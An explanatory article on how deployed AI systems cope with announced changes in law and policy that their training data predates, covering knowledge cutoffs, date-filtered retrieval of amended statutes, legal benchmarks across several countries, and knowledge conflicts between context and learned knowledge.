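# How deployed AI systems can handle announced changes that their training data does not show

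## Announced changes and why training data cannot show them

An AI model learns from records of the past, and people go on using it for months or years after those records end, while laws, prices, policies and habits change. Some of these changes are announced well in advance, as when a parliament passes an act that will apply from January or a railway gives notice of next year's fares. A user may then be able to give the model the announcement, but what the model learned in training still reflects the old situation, so the two can conflict.

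### Learned knowledge, context and the cutoff

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, until the output fits a large body of examples. The model's learned knowledge is whatever training leaves in those weights. A language model learns mostly from text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, including web pages that OpenAI's crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026. Forecasting models learn from numbers. A time-series foundation model, for example, learns from many series, such as sales or hospital admissions, and then forecasts a new series without further training.

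Context is the text or numbers that a user or the surrounding software supplies when the model is in use, such as a question, some documents or the latest values of a series. It does not alter the weights. GPT-6 Astra accepts about a million tokens, according to OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words for Anthropic's recent models, so a whole statute fits easily. In retrieval, software looks up documents and places them in the context before the model answers. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of questions about German statutes, describes retrieval as the standard way to bring in new information without retraining.

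The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Developers seldom move it after releasing a model. According to Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) in *LLMLagBench*, this is because further training of a large model is often impractical and can damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A model's training data can extend past its stated cutoff. OpenAI's product page gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, but its training summary mentions web pages from May and other data from as late as 6 August, four weeks before the model went on sale in the European Union. Anthropic lists June 2026 for all its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and defines its "reliable" cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is fullest and most dependable, so a model may have some later knowledge.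 *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says that such knowledge may extend up to a few months past the cutoff and treats the release date as the only strict upper bound.

Pęzik and colleagues measured models' cutoffs by asking each model 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 and looked for dates at which the average score dropped. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 for events until late 2024, which agrees with xAI's stated cutoff, though the model answered November 2023 when the researchers asked for its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic had declared a cutoff of January 2025. The 0.93 average is hard to interpret because the model declined to answer 47% of the questions from that period, and a refusal can come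 from cautious training as well as from missing knowledge.

Coverage also varies by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff for a particular resource, such as a tax code, which can be much earlier. One cause is that web crawls collect old copies along with new ones. For example, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization hosts a copy of *German Civil Code*, an English translation from Gesetze im Internet, that includes amendments only up to August 2021, so a crawler that visits the page today collects the law as it stood then.

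The result can be a stale answer, one that follows a rule or value that has since been replaced. Stale answers often carry no warning. In one test, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention the EU limit of February 2024, which is exactly 15. The example is imperfect because a European limit does not replace an American one, but nothing in the answer indicated that its information might be out of date.

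### Regime changes, foreseen and unforeseen

One test question in Prior and colleagues gives a simple example of the problem. A landlord gives a tenant notice. The tenant cannot find another home and emails an objection on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it is not a letter with a handwritten signature. Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right, because section 574b of the German Civil Code required written form. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only text form (a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it), so an email is enough. The legal publisher Haufe describes the change in the same way.

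A model learns an estimate of P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y (here, whether an objection's form is valid) given the inputs x (here, an objection by ordinary email). A regime change is a change in P(y | x), after which the relation that the model learned no longer holds. In the tenancy case, P(valid | email) goes from 0 to 1 overnight. If the law instead stayed the same and tenants started to send more emails and fewer letters, the mix of inputs, P(x), would change, but P(y | x) would not, and every old answer would still be right.

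*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls a change in P(y | x) "real concept drift" and a change in P(x) alone "virtual drift". *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) explains that real drift makes a classifier's learned boundary between classes obsolete, so the model has to adapt.

"Drift" is a poor word for a legal change whose start date has been published, though. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define concept drift as an unforeseeable change in the process that generates the data. They exclude movement towards a known outcome, such as hotter weather every summer, which a model can learn as part of the pattern. An announced change is a regime change that is publicly known, at least roughly, before it takes effect. It is foreseeable, so it isn't drift under this definition, but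 a model can't learn it as part of a pattern because the training data contains no earlier instance of it.

Much work on drift concerns detecting it by monitoring incoming data or the model's errors for signs that the relation between inputs and correct outputs has changed. This requires evidence from after the change, often in the form of wrong answers. An announcement makes it possible to act before the change causes any wrong answers.

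If the date counts as one of the inputs, as Read and Žliobaitė allow, an announced change can be described as a single fixed relation, such as "invalid before 2025, valid from 2025". But if the training data ends before the effective date, the date on which the change starts to apply, it contains no case from the second half of that relation. A model could fit every example perfectly and still have learned only "invalid".

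### The dates that matter

A language model is somewhat better placed than a purely numerical model because its training text may include the announcement. Whether it does depends on the order of several dates. In the tenancy case, the order was as follows.

| Date | Event | Role |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The government's bill contains the new wording | Announcement |
| 26 September 2024 | The Bundestag, the federal parliament, adopts the act | The change is nearly certain, its date still open |
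| 29 October 2024 | The law gazette publishes the act | The date is now fixed |
| 1 November 2024 | Training data ends, by the study's assumption | Knowledge cutoff |
| 1 January 2025 | Text form suffices | Effective date |
| 20 February 2025 | The tenant sends the email | Fact date |
| Any day | Someone puts the question to a model | Date of use |

The announcement came in stages. The Bundesrat (2024), the chamber of the German states, printed the government's bill for its first reading. The bill already replaced "in writing" with "in text form" in section 574b, but it could still have failed. The version that the Bundestag adopted in September, printed in the Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), leaves the effective date blank because the date depended on when the law was published. The final act, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024),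 a law to reduce red tape, sets its general starting date as the first day of the quarter after publication. It was published in October, so that date was 1 January. If publication had slipped to January, tenants would have had to keep signing letters until the end of March.

Prior and colleagues class the tenancy question as post-cutoff, which is correct going by the date the new rule took effect. But the gazette published the new wording three days before the cutoff, and the bill had been public for more than seven months, so a model with training data up to 1 November 2024 could have learned about the change from the announcement. It could not have learned from any case under the new rule, because no court had yet accepted an emailed objection under it and no tenants' association had reported how it worked. Meanwhile, years of commentary, sample letters and advice pages described the old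 rule. Without access to the current law, the models in the study mostly got post-cutoff questions wrong.

The fact date is the date of the events that a question is about, and it often decides which rule governs them. It can be far from the date of use, so a system that always applies the law in force on the date of use will sometimes give the wrong rule. For example, a lawyer who asks in December 2026 about an email from December 2024 needs the old rule, although the new one has been in force for almost two years. Similarly, a tenant asking in November 2024 how to object in February 2025 needs a new rule that is not yet in force.

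The effective date may depend on the case. The same act relaxed the written-form rule for long commercial leases, but for leases from before 2025 it kept the old rule until 1 January 2026. If the parties agreed to amend such a lease in the meantime, the new rule applied from the date of that agreement. The act has eleven effective dates, from 1 January 2024 (retroactively) to 1 January 2030. Some of its amendments to the social code start on 1 January 2027, so for every model in use in December 2026 they are still announced changes.

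### Kinds of change

The tenancy amendment replaces one written rule with another. Other announced changes alter the value of a variable that affects the outcome, but not how it affects the outcome. Suppose a country has taxed sugary drinks at 10 to 20 cents a litre throughout the period covered by its sales data, and will charge 50 cents from January. The tax is a covariate, a variable that helps to predict another one, in this case sales. The relation between tax and sales may be stable, but the data contains no sales at 50 cents, so the model has to extrapolate. If the tax had never changed before, the model could not have learned its effect, and the rise would be a regime change in the strict sense, because the same values of the other inputs would go with different sales.

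The announcement itself may also change how people behave. Shoppers stock up in December, and manufacturers change their recipes. Sales then depart from the learned pattern before the tax takes effect, and sales afterwards may differ from what the tax alone would produce.

Some changes are one-off events. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, announces its decisions on scheduled days. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how strongly financial markets fluctuate around these announcements. The ordinary relation may return afterwards, whereas a repealed statute normally stays repealed.

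Finally, the way data are recorded can change while what they describe stays the same. Until the end of 2024, German hotels had to fill in registration forms for all guests; since then, German law has required the forms only for foreign guests. A model that estimates hotel occupancy from the number of forms would show a sharp drop in January 2025 even if occupancy had not changed.

For a deployed system, whether an announcement contains the new answer or only the cause of a change, leaving somebody to estimate the effect, matters more than which of the five kinds the change belongs to. Both cases can occur within any of the kinds, and one line of the German act provides an example of each. It raises the amount of value-added tax in the previous year above which a business must file monthly returns from 7,500 to 9,000 euros. Under this rule, a business that owed 8,000 euros in 2024 does not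 have to file monthly in 2025. Estimating how many monthly returns the tax offices will receive in 2025 requires knowing how many businesses fall between the two amounts and how many lie above both, and the line gives neither number. The hotel forms are an intermediate case, since the older forms also recorded nationality and an analyst can use them to recount past years on the new basis.

When the announcement contains the answer, the difficulty lies in finding the text and applying it to the right dates, and anyone can check the result against the text immediately. When the effect is open, no text contains the right number, and nobody can check a forecast until the data comes in. Forecasters usually start from the neutral forecast, which a model makes without any information about the coming change. They disagree over how far to move away from it, and whether the move is temporary or a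 location shift, a lasting change in the average level. Dudley and colleagues consider prior knowledge about timing that ranges from none to the exact moment, but even when the exact moment is known, the size of the effect still has to be estimated.

Deployed systems and their developers can respond to an announced change in five ways. A system can look up the rule that applies on the date of the facts in question. It can follow a rule given in its context instead of the one it learned in training. It can forecast the effect of the change using the change's date, the planned values of covariates, or a description in words. Its developers can update the model before the change takes effect. Or the system can pass the decision to a person or another system instead of answering.

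## Finding the rule that applies on a given date

When an announcement contains the new rule, a system can look the rule up instead of relying on what it learned in training. But the lookup has to return the version that governs on the fact date, and a statute that a parliament amends every year has many versions under the same number. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) points out that most legal benchmarks skip this step and assume that somebody has already identified the applicable law and that it is still valid.

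### Why similarity search fails

Most retrieval software ranks documents by similarity. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) explains why this works badly for amended law (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation). Successive versions of an article often differ only in a rate or a threshold, so their embeddings are almost the same. The article number doesn't help either, because it can stay the same when the rate changes. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. A question about 2019 is about equally similar to all five versions.

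Many systems store only the current law, so no search can find the version in force in 2019 or the one that takes effect next year. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark built from Thai court cases, concludes that a deployed system must index the law by date and keep repealed provisions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) adds that a system should be able to report that no version was in force on a given date, instead of falling back on the current one.

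### Filtering by date

Prior and colleagues built a system that treats the date as a hard limit and considers relevance only within it. For the tenant's emailed objection, it would work like this:

1. A regular expression, a rule that matches patterns of characters, finds the fact date in the question: February 2025.
2. The language model names the statute that the question concerns: the German Civil Code.
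3. The software discards every version of every section that was not in force on the fact date.
4. The system selects sections from what is left. One variant compares embeddings and takes the six closest passages. In the other, the language model reads the statute's table of contents and picks a few sections.
5. The software places the full text of those sections in the context, and the model answers.

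Step 3 leaves at most one version of each section, so the search no longer has to tell near-identical texts apart. Software by Cymbler and colleagues reverses the order, first finding the five most relevant articles and then fetching the version of each that applied on the date in question.

Step 1 can fail when a question contains more than one date. The tenancy question has two, the landlord's notice on 10 February and the tenant's emailed objection ten days later. Both fall under the new rule, so it doesn't matter which one the software uses. If the notice had arrived in December and the objection in January, the answer would have depended on which date was used, and a regular expression can't determine which one is right.

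### The German and French results

To test their system, Prior and colleagues had a language model write 697 questions from pairs of old and new provisions in six German statutes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked the questions and rejected more than half, often because the amendment was editorial or made no difference to the result. Of the 312 questions that passed, 115 depend on an amendment after the assumed cutoff of November 2024, 113 on an older version of a single provision, and 84 on several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

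The models answered in four settings: unaided, with web search, and with each of the two variants of date-filtered retrieval. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then scored every answer from 0 to 1 on outcome, reasoning, legal basis and the version of the law applied. On the post-cutoff questions, mean scores with date-filtered retrieval were between 0.78 and 0.88 on all four criteria. With web search, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. Unaided, ChatGPT-5.1 averaged about 0.2 on reasoning and on version, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged about 0.1.

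Those means include partial credit. The next table instead gives the percentage of answers that earned full marks for applying the correct version.

| Model | Questions | Unaided | Web search | Date filter, embeddings | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Post-cutoff | 13.9 | 16.5 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Post-cutoff | 5.2 | 55.7 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
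| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law, one provision | 34.5 | 45.1 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law, one provision | 15.0 | 62.8 | 73.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older law, one provision | 12.4 | 15.0 | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law, several provisions | 17.9 | 31.0 | 40.5 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law, several provisions | 9.5 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older law, several provisions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 29.8 | 32.1 |

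The effect of web search varied by model, raising Claude Sonnet 3.7's score from 5% to 56% but barely changing ChatGPT-5.1's on the same questions. Each model used its own developer's search tool and could also answer without searching, which may explain some of the difference.

The outcome scores overstate how well the unaided models do. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion unaided in 40% of post-cutoff cases, but many of the questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would do about as well, and none of its answers earned full marks for reasoning. With date-filtered retrieval, right conclusions rose to 83% and fully correct reasoning to between 46% and 50%. Putting the correct text in the context is therefore not enough, partly because a model may still follow what it learned in training.

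Refusals also varied between models. Unaided, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 post-cutoff questions. ChatGPT-5.1 declined none, so nearly all of its wrong answers came without a warning. Under the prompt, the models had to answer only from the legal texts provided and refuse if these were insufficient. Unaided models had no texts, so refusing was arguably correct, and their low scores partly reflect the instruction. ChatGPT-5.2, by contrast, refused only once unaided on the older-law questions about a single provision, but 11 or 15 times with retrieval, depending on the variant.

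Prior and colleagues also removed the date filter for a subset of questions, which left an ordinary similarity search. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but give no figure.

The French study better isolates the effect of choosing the right version. Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models 209 questions about tax rates and amounts on stated dates. The models averaged 3.0% correct unaided, 2.7% when given the current version of the right article, and 99.1% when given the version for the stated date. When the software had to find both the article and the version, they averaged 98.3%. The low scores are largely due to how the questions were selected. The researchers kept only questions that every model had failed in four attempts, and the current text lacked the answer to all but one of them. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how often models get ordinary questions wrong.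 The high scores are more informative, because they show that date-filtered retrieval almost always works when the question states the date and the answer is a number to copy out. The German questions also require legal reasoning, which probably explains most of the difference between the two studies' results.

Cymbler and colleagues object to the German study's use of a model as judge, since the judge may share the bias it is supposed to measure. They matched article numbers and values automatically instead. Their objection is fair in general but seems to matter little for the German study, because the judge compared each answer with a reference solution and its scores correlated at 0.85 with those of a legal expert who marked 192 answers independently.

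### Errors in both directions

In the post-cutoff questions, the unaided models applied the old law because they had not learned the new one. A model that has learned both tends to make the opposite error, applying the new law where the old one still governs. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TALD-Bench, a benchmark built from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. China's Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other matters in January 2021, but courts still apply those statutes to many disputes about earlier events. The researchers chose the judgments so that half cite the old statutes and half the Code.

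Each model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims and has to name the provisions that apply. Its score is the number of provisions it names in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court cited. Citing an irrelevant article therefore lowers the score even if the version is right. Nine models answered samples of 100 cases from each half four times. All nine scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82% and 1%, respectively. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Code where an old statute governed, and at most 14% were the reverse.

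Ignorance of the old law doesn't explain this failure. Huang and colleagues showed the models 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or from an earlier statute, and the models got 88% to 100% right. Every model also scored above 80% on 16 questions about the rules that decide which law applies. Guessing would give 50% on both tests, and 16 questions is a small sample, but the models could mostly state the rules they failed to apply. One difference is that the test questions were explicitly about time, whereas a model reading a case file has to notice the issue itself.

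Huang and colleagues tried two hints. The short one reminded the model to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively, and the longer one also summarised the rules. On old-law cases, the short hint raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 14% to 47% and Qwen3-80B in its reasoning mode from 3% to 39%. The longer hint raised Qwen3-80B to 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 11% with the short hint and 16% with the longer one. The version of Qwen3-30B without a reasoning mode got worse, falling from 29% to 26% with the short hint and to 16% with the longer one. The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases, which is a serious gap, because a hint that led a model to cite old statutes indiscriminately would also have raised these scores.

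The results for newer models suggest that the worry is justified. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12% on old-law cases and 79% on new-law cases; with medium reasoning effort, it scored 41% and 68%. Between its lowest and second-highest settings, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 3% to 36% on old law and fell from 80% to 61% on new law. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed near 30% on old law and 70% on new law at every setting. Both GPT models gained more on old law than they lost on new law, which is progress, but they also failed some new-law cases that they had previously got right.

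Both kinds of error plausibly arise because models tend to reproduce the version best represented in their training data. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite Chinese statutes as they stood in different years. Accuracy was highest for versions from 2021 and 2022, near the models' cutoffs, and lower for earlier and later ones.

Instructing a system to "always use the newest rule" would correct its answers to post-cutoff questions but make it answer older-law questions wrongly. In one of the German questions, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company 1.2 million euros. The law capped the auditor's liability at 1 million then and caps it at 1.5 million now, so a system that applies the newest rule awards 200,000 euros too much. On TALD-Bench, a system following the instruction would get every old-law case wrong. The instruction also fails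 for announced changes, because the newest rule is not law until its effective date.

Models can get a rule wrong without favouring an older or newer version of it. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on stated dates. Claude Opus 5.5, unaided, answered 46.7% of 880 questions correctly. Only 6.5% of its answers were values from an earlier version. Another 46.4% were wrong in other ways, and most of these matched no value in the provision's recorded history, although some of those histories are incomplete. Telling the model which period to prefer would not correct such answers, because it needs the text of the provision.

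### Recency in search results and in checks

When a system searches the open web instead of a dated collection of statutes, the search itself can favour recent material. With web search, the models in the German study scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on older-law questions about events after October 2014 than on those about earlier events. The other settings showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues therefore attribute the skew to web search and say their evidence of a recency bias in the models themselves is mixed. TALD-Bench, which involves no search, provides much stronger evidence of such a bias.

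Many systems also use a language model to reorder search results, a step called reranking. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages for each query, then added invented publication dates and had the models rank them again. The lowest passage was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier than the one below. The average date in the top ten then moved forward by between 0.8 and 4.8 years, depending on the model and the collection, and one passage moved 95 places. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so bringing in any other passage would have made the average newer. Part of the shift may therefore reflect ordinary variation between rankings. In a separate test, four models chose between two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. Putting an old date on the chosen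 passage and a new one on the other reversed up to about a quarter of the choices. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the dates influenced the larger ones less.

Search agents, which write their own queries, seldom specify a period. Fan and colleagues compared their own agent with others built on the same model. Over the main test tasks, the others wrote between 97 and 227 queries that mentioned a date. Their agent, trained on questions from 13 amendment periods, wrote 502. It could also filter 16 statutes by date, because every article carried its start and end dates. In an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, it retrieved the old Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will cannot override a notarised one. The systems without this filter applied the 2021 Code and reached the opposite result. When reciting provisions for a given date, the agent scored 97 out of 100 for overlap with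 the official text, against 63 for DeepSeek-V3.2 unaided. Over all seven tasks, it averaged 56 against DeepSeek's 51, so precise retrieval helped far more with quoting the law than with applying it.

Publication dates are also a poor guide to which version of a law a commentary discusses. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) links published answers to legal questions with the articles they cite. The wording of 2,013 answers pointed to a different version from the one the dataset had assigned, sometimes older and sometimes newer. A date filter is therefore much safer on statutes, which have official periods of validity, than on the web pages that explain them.

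A developer might add a second model to check whether the documents behind an answer are still current. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four such judges on 48 technical documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force that later documents had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of each old document and its replacement, along with a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup in the record would have done the same. The researchers then deleted half of the entries, so the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force.

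| Judge | Caught from the texts alone, of 24 | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

An incomplete record was therefore worse than no record. The warning helped three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 objected to 8 of 48 documents that a later document had merely updated, whereas it had objected to none when it relied on the record. Shah and colleagues note that amendment records often lag behind new notifications, so gaps are most likely just after a change, when the check matters most.

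### When the text in force is not the rule that applies

A date filter finds the law in force on a given day. Legal theory distinguishes this from the law applicable to a case. Transitional provisions deliberately make the two differ. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied South Korea's rules for deciding which companies count as small or medium enterprises. New size limits took effect on 1 January 2015, but a transitional clause let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A system that retrieves only the new limits will misjudge those companies for more than three years. The German act's extra year for older commercial leases creates the same problem.

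Bae wrote the Korean rules as a program and compared its results with the status that listed companies had reported in 10,901 annual reports. Adding the transitional clause raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. The clause is easy to miss because it is not part of the main text. Korea's official database prints such clauses at the foot of the statute and leaves them there after they expire, so a system has to read each one to know whether it still applies. Even then, the correct rule may be unclear, since lawyers disagree about whether these companies could claim a further three-year grace period after March 2018. In the 189 cases where this matters, the companies' reports supported Bae's reading 130 times.

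More than one law can also apply to a single case. Under the Chinese transitional rules, a contract from before 2021 may fall under the old law for what the parties did before the Code took effect and under the Code for what they did afterwards. Newer provisions can also apply to earlier events, for example where the old law had a gap. Huang and colleagues conclude that date-filtered retrieval alone cannot resolve such cases, because somebody first has to decide which event counts. *NitiBench+* uses the law as it stood on the day of the court's decision, but that convention would give the wrong text for every old-law case in TALD-Bench.

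### Rules enacted but not yet in force

In principle, the same filter handles future law. If the index contains the enacted version with its start date, the system retrieves the new text for a question asked in December 2026 about a payment in February 2027, and the old text for a question about a current payment. The French collection includes versions that take effect as late as 2031. Storing them creates the risk that the system will answer a question about the present with a version that is not yet in force, which Cymbler and colleagues call future-law leakage. People make this mistake too, and some answers in the Vietnamese dataset cite versions that had not yet taken effect.

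None of these benchmarks measures how well a system handles such rules before they start. Cymbler and colleagues leave future-law leakage to later work. Nicolaysen's collection contains 23 questions dated February 2027, but the main analysis excludes them because the legal texts were collected earlier, in October 2026. *LexKairos*, a benchmark of Chinese law by Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), comes closest. Some of its questions test whether a model can tell if a statute was in force on a given date, and the sample question uses a date before the statute took effect. The best model answered 93% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, though no model could name the version in force on a given date more than 61% of the time. But the sample statute has been in force since the 1990s, so a model can answer from what it learned about the statute's later history, which doesn't yet exist for a rule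 that starts next month.

Future rules are also harder to filter by date, because they are less certain. When the Bundestag adopted the German act, for example, its effective date was still open, so software could not have assigned it a period of validity. A legislature may later postpone or amend a rule before it takes effect. An index of future law therefore needs to record when each version was last checked as well as when it is due to take effect.

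## Getting a model to use new information over what it learned

A model can give an outdated answer even when the right text is in its context. Some of the errors that remained in the German study after date-filtered retrieval reflect the difficulty of law, but others may come from a knowledge conflict, a contradiction between pieces of information available to the model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats a common division of these conflicts into three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts what the model learned in training. In an inter-context conflict, parts of the context contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the learned knowledge is itself inconsistent, so the answer varies with the wording of the question.

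The tenancy amendment could cause all three kinds of conflict. A model that learned "written form" may read a section that requires only text form. A search may return that section together with an old advice page. The training data may contain both years of commentary on the old rule and the bill that replaced it.

### Old rules in the weights

Experiments in 2024 found that models often, but not always, follow the text they are given when it conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie and colleagues found that models followed a fluent passage contradicting their learned knowledge 96% of the time, a figure cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). When the context held evidence for both sides, however, models often kept to what they had learned. *ClashEval*, a benchmark from the same year, altered the answers in retrieved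 passages by varying amounts. Models replaced their own correct answer with the altered one more than 60% of the time, but did so less often the further the altered answer was from the truth. This is a problem for announced changes because a model may mistake an accurate report of a large reform for an error.

Newer results are also mixed. With a single passage in the context, four of the five models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed it in 94% to 100% of cases, almost regardless of how certain their learned knowledge was. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context changes models' answers least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance to the context better than how well known it was. Tax rates, office holders and statutes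 all change over time, and training data tends to contain several versions of them.

A model may also have learned about a change and still not apply it. On 12 June 2025 Vietnam's National Assembly voted to cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34, with the new units operating from 1 July. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province old addresses belong to. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it named the new province for at least half of 80 addresses when the question began with "after the 2025 reorganization". At least twenty models passed. Without that phrase, 14 of the twenty named only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. Adding just a post-reform month and year to the question raised the figure to as much as 100%.

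The questions name districts that the reform abolished, so one could fairly read them as being about the old map. But someone copying an address from an old letter probably wants the current province.

A date helps only with details that the model has learned, and other details have to come from retrieval. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could all name the successors of all 29 provinces that had been merged into a province with a different name. But they gave the correct new name of a ward, the smallest unit, only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, respectively, even when the question mentioned the reform.

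### Old and new values in the same context

Retrieved documents and long conversations often contain both an old value and the new one. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes models that often repeat an outdated fact from one text even though the correction is in the same context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) examine this failure in *When Context Changes*, using the Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM) benchmark.

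The core of CICM is 1,200 dialogues in which a user states preferences about meals, music or ways of learning and later changes them. The model has to give the current preference. Other parts of the benchmark involve bookings under changing constraints and long logs of warehouse or software operations. A program sets the values and their order, so the researchers know which value is current and can tell whether a wrong answer is an old value of the right variable (which they call "stale binding"), a value of another variable, or something else.

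In a simpler test, a text repeatedly assigns new values to one variable. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave 333 wrong answers, and 331 of them were old values. It made almost no errors on equally long texts without updates, so length alone did not cause the errors. Larger models can handle more updates, but with 256 old identifiers in the context, GPT-4o still returned an old one in 32 of 36 cases, even when allowed a sentence of reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right.

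Stronger models often fail when each update depends on earlier ones. In each of 40 logs, 2,048 operations move items among 16 slots, and the model has to name the item in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of the 40 correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, named an earlier occupant of the slot in 13, and reached its output limit in the other 9. Both models got all 40 right when given only the final contents of the slots.

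These logs test bookkeeping more than the reading of an amended rule, and one mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong. In the booking tasks, which are more like ordinary amendments, four reasoning models chose the best option under the current constraints in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. Their remaining answers were missing, cut off or badly formatted rather than outdated. A strong model is therefore unlikely to misapply a single clear amendment merely because the old text is also present.

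One variant of the logs resembles an announced change. Some operations are marked as pending and take effect only if a later line confirms them, much as the German act depended on publication in the law gazette. Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 such logs correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the same operations took effect immediately. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

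### Why the old value wins

Guo and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to test whether a model that gives an old value has lost the new one. The probe takes the final layer's activations *h* at the point where the answer begins and computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), a probability for each of 21 candidate values. They fitted *W* and *b* on other dialogues. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. With randomly reassigned labels, it gave 3% to 6%. The new value was therefore still present inside the model, although a probe can't show that the model uses it.

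The researchers trace the error to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Each earlier position gets a score *s*, and its weight is proportional to e^*s*. In their simplified one-layer model, the chance of copying a value equals its attention weight. With one current value *c* and *k* old ones, and leaving out a scaling constant, that gives

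P(current) = e^*s*_c / (e^*s*_c + e^*s*_1 + … + e^*s*_k).

If four old values have the same score as the current one, the model picks the current value only one time in five, even though no information has been lost. Measurements in Qwen fit this account. The old values' share of the attention given to old and current values was 19 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers, after adjustment for length.

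The intervention leaves the model's weights unchanged. In selected parts of the attention mechanism, it adds a constant β to the scores at the positions of the current value and subtracts β from those at the positions of the old values, which multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by e^(2β). With β adjusted to each input, the method corrected 2,558 of 2,848 old-value errors across five models and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. The table compares the percentage of correct answers for this method with that for a plain reminder, which states the current value just before the question.

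| Model | No help | Attention shifted | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |

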